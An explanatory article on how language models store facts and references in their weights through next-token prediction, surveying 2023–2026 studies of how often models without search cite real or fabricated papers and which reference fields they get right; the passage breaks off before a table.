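# How language models give coherent, referenced answers without access to their sources

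## How predicting the next word stores facts and references

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Many of these chatbots can now search the web, but the underlying model can also answer without search or supplied documents, which researchers call closed-book use. A closed-book answer can be specialised and correct, and it can cite a real paper, complete with authors, journal, year and a working identifier, but it can also cite a paper that does not exist.

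Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models without web search to supply it. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at naming a real paper with an identifier that led to it, doing so in 77.6% of its responses. The team did not check whether the paper supported the passage. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses named a paper that the team could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. The models produced the real and invented references by the same procedure.

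### Predicting the next token

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts: a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

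The model uses the same loop to answer a question. If the text so far is "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", the model should give "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is part of the text, it should give "Darwin" a high probability. It also generates references this way, one token at a time.

Training needs no human labels, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. The training program scores each prediction with a number called the loss:

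loss = −log p(true next token, given all the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 when the model gives the true token a probability of 0.44, 0.01 when the probability is 0.99, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers in the network that determine its predictions, to lower the average loss. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while people use the model.

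Facts get into the weights because a lot of text is hard to predict without them, even though the loss has no term for truth. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples is the sentence "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf". Grammar alone narrows the word after "is" to something like a name. To use invented probabilities, a model with only grammar might give "Virginia" a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9, while a model whose weights link the title to its author might give it 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. Because the link lowers the loss, training moves the weights towards it each time this sentence or a similar one appears.

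Scholarly text contains many words that general knowledge of English does little to predict, such as the name of the third author of a cardiology trial. The Pile, an open training collection of 825 gigabytes that Jurafsky and Martin describe, includes research papers from PubMed, the biomedical index, along with their reference lists. How strongly training pushes a model to store these details depends on how often they are repeated. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that recall of references rises with the size of the model and with how much has been written on the topic.

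After this first stage, called pretraining, developers train the model further in two stages that turn it from a text predictor into a chatbot. In instruction tuning, they train it on instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, they train it towards responses that people preferred over alternatives. Jurafsky and Martin credit pretraining with most of what the model has learned about the world.

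### Where an answer can come from

A chatbot's answer can draw on the weights, on text in the prompt, or on pages that a search tool fetches. The prompt holds the question, any document the user pastes in, and usually some standing instructions from the developer. Fetched pages also reach the model as text before the answer, so the model processes them much like a pasted document. Neither the prompt nor the fetched pages change the weights. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, prompting alters only the context and the network's temporary activity, so the model does not retain a pasted paper for the next conversation.

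In closed-book use, the model does not consult a copy of any document. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes the models as sets of numbers, plus code to interpret them, that retain no copies of the training text. OpenAI is describing its own product, but a comparison of sizes supports the claim for the text as a whole. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes, which makes the text more than 200 times the size of the model. OpenAI's claim is about the form of storage, however. Weights can still encode some passages well enough for a model to reproduce them word for word, which is called verbatim memorisation, and researchers have extracted such passages from working models.

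Answering from the weights and answering from a supplied text are separate abilities, and models rank differently on them. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored models on closed-book questions, on staying faithful to a supplied document, and on questions with a search tool. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on the closed-book questions and 36.2% on the documents, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 62.1%. With search, the two were nearly level at 74.8% and 73.2%. Each test has its own questions, so subtracting a model's closed-book score from its search score does not give the benefit of search. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) also found that models relied heavily on their weights even when search was available, so an answer from a model with a search tool did not necessarily come from the search.

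Closed-book testing goes back to Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019). In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, they gave BERT, an early Google model, sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". On facts from the Wikidata database, the larger BERT ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time, and 74.5% of the time for one-to-one relations such as a country and its capital. This task is closely related to next-token prediction, except that BERT uses the words on both sides of the blank. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) asked Google's T5 models plain questions and named the task "closed-book question answering", after an exam without notes. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 50.1% with 11 billion. They also pointed out that the training objective doesn't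 guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact, and that T5 "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure".

### A famous paper and an obscure one

A small calculation gives a feel for how a model can be fluent and wrong at once. All the probabilities in it are illustrative.

A language model might have to complete two references. One is for "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The other is for a paper on a narrow subject that only a handful of later papers cite. Many web pages repeat the details of the famous paper. *Transformers and Large Language Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, reproduces text from the paper's first page, including the conference (NIPS 2017) and the city (Long Beach). Each such page in the training text exposes the model to the same details again.

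Suppose a famous paper and an obscure one each have a reference of 32 tokens. Twenty of these tokens are formatting, such as the commas between surnames, the brackets around the year and the full stop at the end. The model can learn these from any reference in its training text, so it gives each a probability of 0.999 for both papers. The other twelve are pieces of names and title words, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 for the famous paper and 0.7 for the obscure one. The probability of the whole reference is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

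| | Famous paper | Obscure paper |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 formatting tokens right | 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98 | 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98 |
| All 12 name and title tokens right | 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89 | 0.7¹² ≈ 0.014 |
| Whole reference right | ≈ 0.87 | ≈ 0.014 |
| Average loss per token | 0.004 | 0.13 |

So the model gets the obscure reference right about once in 70 attempts, though it formats it correctly 98 times in 100. The reference's average loss is 0.13 per token, far lower than the 0.82 for the word "all" in the earlier example, so token by token it is fairly easy to predict. Training rewards a low average loss, but a reader needs the whole reference to be correct, including every surname.

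When a model gets a surname wrong, it usually still gives a surname, because most of the probability not assigned to the correct token goes to other tokens that fit the same slot. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT's answers were generally of the right type even when they were false. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence, BERT's top five candidates were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna, and the first three had almost equal probability.

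The figure of 0.014 holds if the program samples from the probabilities unchanged. Developers can lower a setting called temperature, which concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95. A true token with a probability of 0.7 is always the most likely one, so a program that took the top token every time would write even the obscure reference perfectly. With a real obscure paper, however, the true surname may not be the most likely token, and then a low temperature produces the same wrong name on every run.

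Mistakes also carry forward. During training, the model always predicts the next word from real text, but in use it also predicts from what it has just written. An invented first author therefore influences its prediction of the second, and generation has no step that checks either name against a record.

### Recall, generalisation and fabrication

Recall means producing a specific fact or string that the training text contained, as when a model completes the sentence about *A Room of One's Own* with "Virginia Woolf". Generalisation means producing correct content that the training text did not contain by applying patterns learned from it, as when a model correctly works out a sum that never appeared there. Fabrication, which the literature usually calls hallucination, means producing specific content that corresponds to nothing real. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025)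 reports a typical case in which GPT-4.1 was asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. It returned a correctly formatted reference to a paper that does not exist.

A single reference can mix correct and incorrect details. Topaz and colleagues describe a response that gave the exact title of a published study on cardiovascular adipose tissue with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. So it makes sense to judge each field (authors, title, year, venue, identifier) separately.

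Readers often cannot tell from the output which process produced it. Checking references against an index catches most fabrication, although a real work missing from the index will look invented. Telling recall from generalisation is harder. Morris and colleagues give the example of "What is 2¹⁰⁰?", whose 31-digit answer would look the same whether a model had stored it or worked it out. They add that a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string, so outputting a string does not prove that the model had memorised it. In a reference, a correct PubMed number is better evidence of recall than a correct publication year, because the year could be a decent guess from the topic, while the number is very hard to guess from the topic or title.

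Morris and colleagues propose measuring memorisation in bits instead. They compare the model under study with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the kind of text in question:

memorised bits = log₂ [ max(p_model, p_reference) / p_reference ]

where each p is the probability that a model gives to the string. If the reference model gives a certain title a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and the model under study gives it 2⁻⁴, then the latter holds 56 bits specific to that title. For 2¹⁰⁰, a reference model that can do arithmetic already gives the answer a high probability, so very little counts as memorised.

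This method separates memorisation from generalisation cleanly for random strings, which contain nothing general to learn. On ordinary text, the separation depends on the choice of reference model. Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on much more data, including the data under study, so a fact that the larger model had memorised would be counted as generalisation. The method also needs the exact probabilities from both models, which someone reading a chatbot's answer does not have.

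Other researchers study the network's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A feature is a direction in that activity that stands for something recognisable, such as a known person. The amount of activity along the direction indicates how strongly that thing is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats the idea that concepts correspond to such directions as a working hypothesis that still lacks rigorous proof.

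A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's internal activity (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025). *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses probes to flag fabricated names, dates and citations token by token. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) stresses that a probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads.

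## How often models cite real works without search, and which works

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. They found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, according to Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026).

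Later tests have produced rates well above and well below these, even for a single model. Naser describes a study by Linardon and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder and 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the topics.

### Model size and the amount written on a topic

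In *Predictable Confabulations*, Matthew Smith and colleagues measured the effect of topic by asking each of 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics form six groups of four, each ordered from broad to narrow. The education group, for example, runs from "education", for which the open index OpenAlex lists 5.9 million works, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", for which it lists 32. The models returned 8,913 references in all.

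A checking service called SourceVerify looked up every reference and compared its fields with the records it found. The title and identifier each count for 25% of the score, the authors for 20%, and the year and venue for 15% each. A field scores 1 if it matches the record, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if the service can't confirm it. The team then multiplied the result by a relevance score of 1, 0.5 or 0, which another language model assigned, and called the product "quality". Quality runs from 0 to 1, but it isn't the share of references that are real, because a list of real papers loses points if the years are wrong or the papers are on a neighbouring subject.

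Average quality across the topics ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3 8B, a small Alibaba model run with reasoning mode off, to 0.85 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.81 and GPT-5 scored 0.76.

Sixteen of the models have known sizes and a "dense" design, meaning that all their weights take part in every prediction. To these the team fitted a formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

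P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of works that OpenAlex lists on the topic, a stand-in for how much of the training text dealt with it. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 at z = 0. Ten times as many parameters raises z by α, fitted at 1.48, and ten times as many works raises it by β, fitted at 0.46. The constant term, γ, is −5.19.

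The formula is based on a signal-to-noise ratio. On this account, a network stores more facts than it has independent directions in its internal activity, so the directions for different facts overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the network reads out one fact, it also picks up a little of the others as noise. If the network has N dimensions to store facts in, two randomly chosen directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000, so a bigger model has less noise. The signal is how strongly training has written the fact into the weights, and it grows with repetition. The model recalls the fact when the signal exceeds the noise.

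If signal and noise both follow power laws, the logarithm of their ratio is a weighted sum of log P and log S, the expression inside the brackets. The logistic curve follows less strictly from the theory. Smith and colleagues chose it because it keeps the score between 0 and 1. They present their data as consistent with the superposition account, not as proof of it. They could not check the two power laws separately because the fit shows only their combined effect.

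The paper never gives the unit of P, but the coefficients settle it. Entering 8,000,000,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model gives a quality above 0.999 on every topic, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, averaged 0.32. Entering 8 gives sensible values, so P must be in billions. For that model and a topic with 1.2 million papers, about the size of the climate change literature, the calculation is:

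z = 1.48 × 0.90 + 0.46 × 6.08 − 5.19 ≈ −1.06, so quality ≈ 0.26

| Predicted quality | Topic with 1.2 million papers | Topic with 32 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

For a topic with about 30,000 papers, in the middle of the team's range, the formula gives 0.14 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.67 for one with 405 billion. The two 405-billion-parameter models in the study came close to this, averaging 0.64 and 0.70. The two 8-billion-parameter models averaged 0.32 and 0.05, so the formula's value at that size falls between the averages of two models that behave quite differently.

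Under these coefficients, doubling a model's parameters raises z by 0.45, which almost exactly offsets a tenfold drop in the number of papers on a topic. A model with 70 billion parameters reaches a quality of 0.5 on topics with roughly 220,000 papers, and one with 405 billion reaches it with roughly 800. A model with 8 billion would need more than 200 million papers, but the largest topic in the study has only 8.6 million.

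Narrow topics remain hard even for the largest model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and rounding doesn't explain the difference. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because the fitted data only go up to 405 billion parameters.

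The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.60) across 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic adds another 18%. Some of the rest comes from differences between model families. Llama models score above the trend for their size, while Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models score below it. Within a single family, size and topic explain 74% to 94% of the variation, but two of the four families had only three models each.

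This evidence is correlational, as the team acknowledges. Nobody varied the amount of training text on a topic while keeping everything else fixed, and the team had no access to the training text. A topic with 1.2 million papers also offers far more right answers than one with 32, since any relevant climate paper will do, and an invented title has more real ones to resemble. Some of the topic effect may therefore reflect how many real papers there are to match rather than how well the model remembers any of them. Smith and colleagues concede that their paper count doesn't separate these two effects.

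There is also a conflict of interest, because Smith co-founded SourceVerify, the service that graded the references. The other four authors checked the service without him, and his own ratings are excluded from the reported accuracy. The human raters agreed with the service on 94.4% of 301 ratings. In the 17 disagreements, the service failed to confirm real papers that the model had cited with some detail wrong. It never marked an invented reference as real, so the scores are more likely to be a little too low than too high. The team also released the graded references from the open models so that others can repeat the analysis.

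### Which works models recall

Larger models tend to cite less famous papers. This fits the idea that recall depends on how often a model saw a paper in training, since small models would then remember only the most famous ones. Among the references that SourceVerify confirmed, the median paper cited by Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations. The median was 806 for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 589 for a version that another developer had trained further. Across ten models, the median fell by a little more than half for each tenfold increase in parameters.

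A paper with even the lowest of these median citation counts is well known. Naser gives 50 to 100 citations as typical for papers in the four fields he studied. He also found that, depending on the model, 77% to 92% of confirmed references led to open-access papers, compared with a baseline of 50% to 55% of the literature. His count is an imperfect measure of memory because it includes some papers that the models chose from supplied lists, but papers that anyone can download are also the most likely to end up in training text.

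When asked for ten relevant references, a model can choose which works to list. It may list famous papers because they suit the request, even if it could also recall obscure ones. Smith and colleagues similarly note that they measured each model's most confident output, not its recall of papers in general. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from a passage and asked the model for that reference. Their test doesn't let the model choose which work to cite, and is closer to what a researcher with a specific claim to support would need.

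Small models reuse a few names and titles. Llama 3.2 1B wrote 215 references, and SourceVerify could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine references on political science cited the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with a different year each time. Qwen3 8B used 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. The model has learned what an author's name looks like and which names are common, but it seems to have little information about who wrote what.

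Among the Llama 3.1 models, recall of references improves gradually with size. SourceVerify fully verified 30% of references from the 8-billion-parameter model, 63% from the 70-billion version and 72% from the 405-billion base version, while the share it could not verify fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%. Most of the remaining references had some fields right and some wrong. These are hard to classify because a misremembered real paper can look the same as an invented one that happens to resemble a real paper.

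Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, report a result that seems to contradict this. They collected 293 award-winning papers on language technology and had experts write 100 questions in each of nine languages, with every question about a single paper. Sixteen models gave more than 7,000 answers, which the experts marked. The papers behind wrong answers had almost the same distribution of citation counts as the papers behind right ones. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the nine languages after the team corrected for running several tests.

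The type of question mattered more. Questions that asked the model to fill in a missing item, such as a name, led to hallucinations in 360 of 506 cases, compared with 14 of 40 for questions that asked it to verify something.

The difference between the tasks probably explains the result. The CAP prompts gave each paper's title and authors, and sometimes the start of its abstract, so the models had to recall what was in the paper, not its reference. One question asks which Indian languages a paper used in its tests. Later papers that cite that work repeat its authors, title and year but seldom the list of languages, so this kind of detail can appear in only a handful of documents even when the paper has a thousand citations.

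The choice of papers and models also made an effect hard to detect. Award-winning papers are rarely obscure, so their citation counts span a narrower range than those in the literature at large. Most of the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, a size at which recall is uniformly weak on Smith's figures. And with 100 papers per language, only a fairly large difference would have shown up. So CAP is weak evidence against a link between citation counts and recall of references, a link that *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* also reports, with thresholds. But CAP does give good reason not to assume that a model knows what a paper found just because it can cite the paper correctly.

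### What the request changes

Naser tested ten commercial models without search, mostly from their developers' small and mid-range tiers, on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. A program checked the resulting 69,557 citations against three indexes and scored each one from 0 to 100, with the title counting for 60% and the authors and year for 20% each. Naser counted any citation scoring below 80 as a hallucination. By that rule, the hallucination rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

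More than half of the citations that failed this strict rule (58.3%) scored between 65 and 79. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 citations from this band, and it judged 71 of them to be real papers. Counting all citations in the band as real would greatly lower the failure rates and change how the models rank.

| Share of citations without a match | Score below 80 | Score below 65 |
|---|---|---|
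| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten models | 41.7% | 17.4% |

Most of the citations counted as hallucinations in the headline figures are therefore references to real papers with some details wrong. They are still bad references, but the model has partly recalled a real paper rather than made one up.

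Some of Naser's comparisons hold under both rules. Llama 4 Maverick did better than the smaller Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5-mini did better than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini had far fewer failures than GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had more than Claude Haiku 3.5. Under the strict rule, the failure rate also varied by field. It was 26.6% for AI and 50.1% for structural engineering, which publishes mainly in subscription journals.

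Naser also tested two versions of the prompt. The failure rate was 55.0% when the prompt asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, and 74.1% when it asked for key papers among recent advances from 2020 to 2025. All ten models did worse on recent work. Older landmark papers have had decades to accumulate mentions. A paper from 2025 may have appeared after a model's training text was collected, in which case a model with more capacity couldn't recall it either.

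These two rates, 55.0% and 74.1%, can't cover the same citations as the per-model figures, because any average of them would be at least 55.0% and the overall failure rate is 41.7%. Naser doesn't explain the mismatch, but his appendix suggests a cause. Some prompts supplied a list of papers and asked the model to pick the five most relevant. These picks count towards the 69,557 citations, and a title copied from a list of real papers will nearly always match. If free recall failed about 65% of the time and the picks almost never did, free recall would have to make up about two thirds of the citations to give an overall rate of 41.7%. The prompts would produce close to that share, since the free-recall ones asked for at least eight papers and the others for five.

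The chi-squared value he reports (917.6) would require about 23,000 citations, given failure rates of 55.0% and 74.1% in two groups of similar size. That is about half the number free recall should have supplied. He may instead have counted each distinct title once, which would also raise the failure rates, because real titles recur across models and runs while invented ones mostly don't.

On either reading, the per-model rates overstate closed-book recall. The effect could be largest for GPT-5-mini, which produced only 3,555 citations. The design seems to include about 600 prompts per model in which the model picks works from a list. At five picks each, those prompts would account for about 3,000 citations, leaving about 550 from memory.

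The same problem affects the study's tip to check whether different models, or repeated runs of one model, agree on a reference. Titles that only one model gave matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, against 95.6% for titles that three or more gave. Titles that one model gave in at least two of three runs matched 88.9% of the time, against 28.6% for titles that appeared once. It makes sense that real references would be more stable, since different models can learn the same real paper in training, but nothing in training makes them likely to invent the same one. But several models choosing from the same supplied list will also agree on real papers, without recalling any of them. If the figures include those choices, checking for agreement helps less than they suggest.

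#### Is fabrication caused by the prompt?

In a further set of 3,030 responses, Naser told the models not to cite papers, authors or references, and his program found no formal citations. The instructions, which he prints in the appendix, gave the ban in capital letters, and the question repeated it. The result shows that the models followed an instruction, so it can't support his conclusion that hallucinated citations are "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic". To test whether models cite unasked, one would have to put the same question without mentioning references.

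Even if that better experiment found zero, the prompt would not be the cause of fabrication in the sense that matters here. A model can fabricate a reference only if it writes one, and a request makes it write one. But whether that reference is real depends on what is in the weights. Otherwise it would be hard to explain why results under the same instructions vary so much between models and between fields.

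Some requests make fabrication more likely. In his free-recall prompt, Naser told models to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers they were confident existed. A model that can recall only five papers on the topic has to break one of those instructions.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, isolated the effect of the request more cleanly by giving four models the same 144 questions under five sets of instructions, without search. A program checked the 17,443 citations against two indexes. With a plain request for five references, it could confirm 38.1% of those from Claude Sonnet and 23.5% of those from GPT-4o. When the request also set a range of publication years, always ending in 2025 and usually about five years long, the figures dropped to 11.9% and 1.9%. The models almost always gave years within the range (at most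 2.6% of the references fell outside it), but the program could not find most of the papers.

When Zhao and colleagues asked for a survey with eight references instead of five, the confirmed share of Claude Sonnet's references rose to 47.5%. The share for Qwen 2.5 14B, a much weaker model at this task, fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. They suggest that Claude Sonnet could recall enough real references to fill the longer list. Qwen, the smaller model, could presumably recall very few.

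These percentages somewhat understate how many references are real because the program left 36% to 61% of citations unresolved. The team checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, but could not settle the other 15. Reassigning the unresolved citations in those proportions changes the totals but none of the effects of the instructions.

*Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) compares 36 academic-style documents that Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot wrote under different instructions. The documents had more invalid or inconsistent references when citation requirements were stricter, and more often contained unsupported claims when there were no such requirements. The sample is small, but the result is a caution against reading Naser's zero as good news. Banning references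 removes false ones, but it also removes the part of an answer that a reader could most easily check.

### Specialised questions without references

In most closed-book tests, the answer is a fact rather than a source. These tests are easier to grade than tests of references and cover many more subjects. The most specialised current one is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, engineering and software. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

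Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in September 2026, with 67% of questions right. Artificial Analysis also computes an index from −100 to 100 by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so declining to answer doesn't change a model's score. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and GPT-6 Astra scored 44. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9%.

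In the paper that introduced the test, the best index of any model was 4.8. A few months later, in April 2026, the most accurate model, GPT-5.5, had an index of 20, according to Artificial Analysis. It answered 57% of the questions correctly, which implies that it got about 37% wrong.

The site also lists a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so it measures how often the model answers wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't know. Based on the figures above, the rate for Claude Fable 5.1 is roughly 73%. The lowest rate on the site, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A model that knows very little can get such a low rate by declining nearly everything it can't answer.

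The questions in the closed-book part of the FACTS leaderboard are more general, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes them as "trivia style". Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4% right, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, and Google DeepMind reports that it made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 got 55.8% right, declined 13.3%, and attempted but did not get right the remaining 31% or so. It was right on 64% of the questions it attempted. These results are from December 2025, and several of the models now leading AA-Omniscience came out later.

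How often a model declines to answer depends on how the question is worded, which makes wrong-answer rates hard to compare. The clearest measurement comes from Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a version of a Google test with 1,000 short factual questions. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. The two Claude models would therefore have had low raw accuracy scores mainly because they declined to answer. In August 2026, Epoch AI added a few lines to every question, telling the model that this was a guessing game with no penalty for a wrong answer. Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI withdrew the old scores.

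The new scores better measure what the weights contain, because every model now has to give its best guess. But they are less useful for predicting what a user will see, since a model that would normally have declined now gives wrong answers instead. The question writers also deliberately made the test hard by keeping questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and later filtering against newer models removed more of the easy ones. A score on this test is therefore weak evidence of how often a model errs on everyday questions.

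## Which parts of a reference models get right

The paper on RFM analysis that GPT-4.1 invented, mentioned earlier, consists largely of pieces of real papers. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, looked for the origin of each piece. Its first two authors, Chitturi and Raghunathan, share their names with Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, who co-wrote a marketing paper in 2007. Its title, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", begins like that of a 2005 paper by three other researchers, "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis". Its journal, the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, also exists.

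A composite reference is a fabrication made of parts of different real works. Niimi matched the parts by resemblance, without access to the training text, and some matches are more convincing than others. Two surnames from the same marketing paper are unlikely to be a coincidence, although GPT-4.1 got both authors' initials wrong. The journal is weaker evidence, because any invented marketing paper needs a marketing journal. The invented title follows the real one for four words, then continues with more common words. Token-by-token generation doesn't require all the pieces to come from one paper.

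### Accuracy and citation counts

Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar. Fifteen were correct in every detail, 68 were real papers with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. An extended version of the study, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, analyses the same 100 references.

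Niimi measured how close each reference came to the real record with a program that turns texts into lists of numbers and compares the lists, giving 1 for identical texts. This similarity rose with the logarithm of the cited paper's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. (The calculation covers 81 references, although Niimi counted 83 as real.) A reference can score high despite serious errors, as one with invented co-authors, the wrong venue and the wrong pages still got 0.80.

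Niimi then rescaled the similarities to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a logistic curve:

rescaled similarity = σ(0.523 ln C − 2.360)

C is the number of citations, and σ is the same logistic function as in Smith's formula for size and topic. The curve passes 0.5 at about 90 citations, which Niimi interprets as the point where the model begins to shift from making references up to recalling them. Niimi says near-verbatim recall begins at the second threshold, about 1,200 citations. GPT-4.1 reproduced the reference for a 2021 paper on tabular data with 1,248 citations almost perfectly, including the page numbers, and it listed all 12 authors for a computer-vision paper with more than 75,000 citations.

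The second threshold, 1,248 citations, is much weaker than it sounds, because Niimi took it from the least-cited paper in the cluster of near-perfect references rather than from the curve. The curve is at 0.80 for that number of citations and only 0.92 for 10,000. The threshold therefore shows that a paper with 1,248 citations can be recalled almost perfectly, not that papers above this level usually are. Half of the 100 references had more than about 800 citations, yet only 15 were fully correct, and the errors Niimi prints include papers with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. The study covers one model and 100 references, all from computer science, and it supports a gradual rise better than it supports either threshold.

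As a paper's citation count rises, some fields of its reference become accurate sooner than others. Niimi checked seven fields separately in the 68 partly correct references. Titles and first authors began to improve at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journals were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations and improved after that, while volume and page numbers were unreliable at every citation count. Niimi's explanation is that blog posts, lectures and other papers often mention a paper's title and first author, but the other details rarely appear outside reference lists. A model can therefore see a famous paper's title thousands of times in training and its page range far less often.

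### When similar papers get mixed up

The most-cited paper among Niimi's printed errors is "Generative Adversarial Networks", a 2020 article by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues on a method for generating images. GPT-4.1 gave the right authors and journal, but called the article "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". The first half is the title of the same group's 2014 conference paper. The second half is the subtitle of a well-known 2013 survey of representation learning, a different subject. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote that survey and is also the last author in the generated list.

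These papers have plenty of citations, so a lack of exposure can't explain the error. Niimi attributes it to interference between similar memories, like that in a Hopfield network, an early mathematical model of memory in which similar patterns can merge into a false one. Niimi presents this as an analogy and did not test it inside GPT-4.1.

A model can also give the whole record of the wrong paper. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* describes a case where GPT-5 did this with two papers by a researcher named Yamashita. The wrong paper had the same first author, disease and year as the right one but came from another journal, and the volume, issue and pages all matched that journal. This error is harder to notice than a composite because all the fields agree with each other. In another case, Gemini identified a famous 2012 conference paper correctly but gave a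 page range that was the right length and off by nine pages. The study takes this as a sign that the model had memorized the paper's length but not its position in the volume. The model may not have memorized the length either, because conference papers often fill the same page limit.

### Nine models, field by field

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, tested nine open models on a much larger scale. They asked each model for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer-science topics, in eight citation styles, for about 12,000 references per model and 108,000 in all. Each reference had five fields: authors, title, year, venue and DOI, the permanent code that publishers register for a document. The team checked the fields against OpenAlex records and had GPT-5.4-mini recheck doubtful cases with web search. Two experts agreed with 93% of 200 sampled verdicts.

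The table shows the percentage of correct entries when the team asked for 15 references at a time. The "R1" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning generated by its R1 model.

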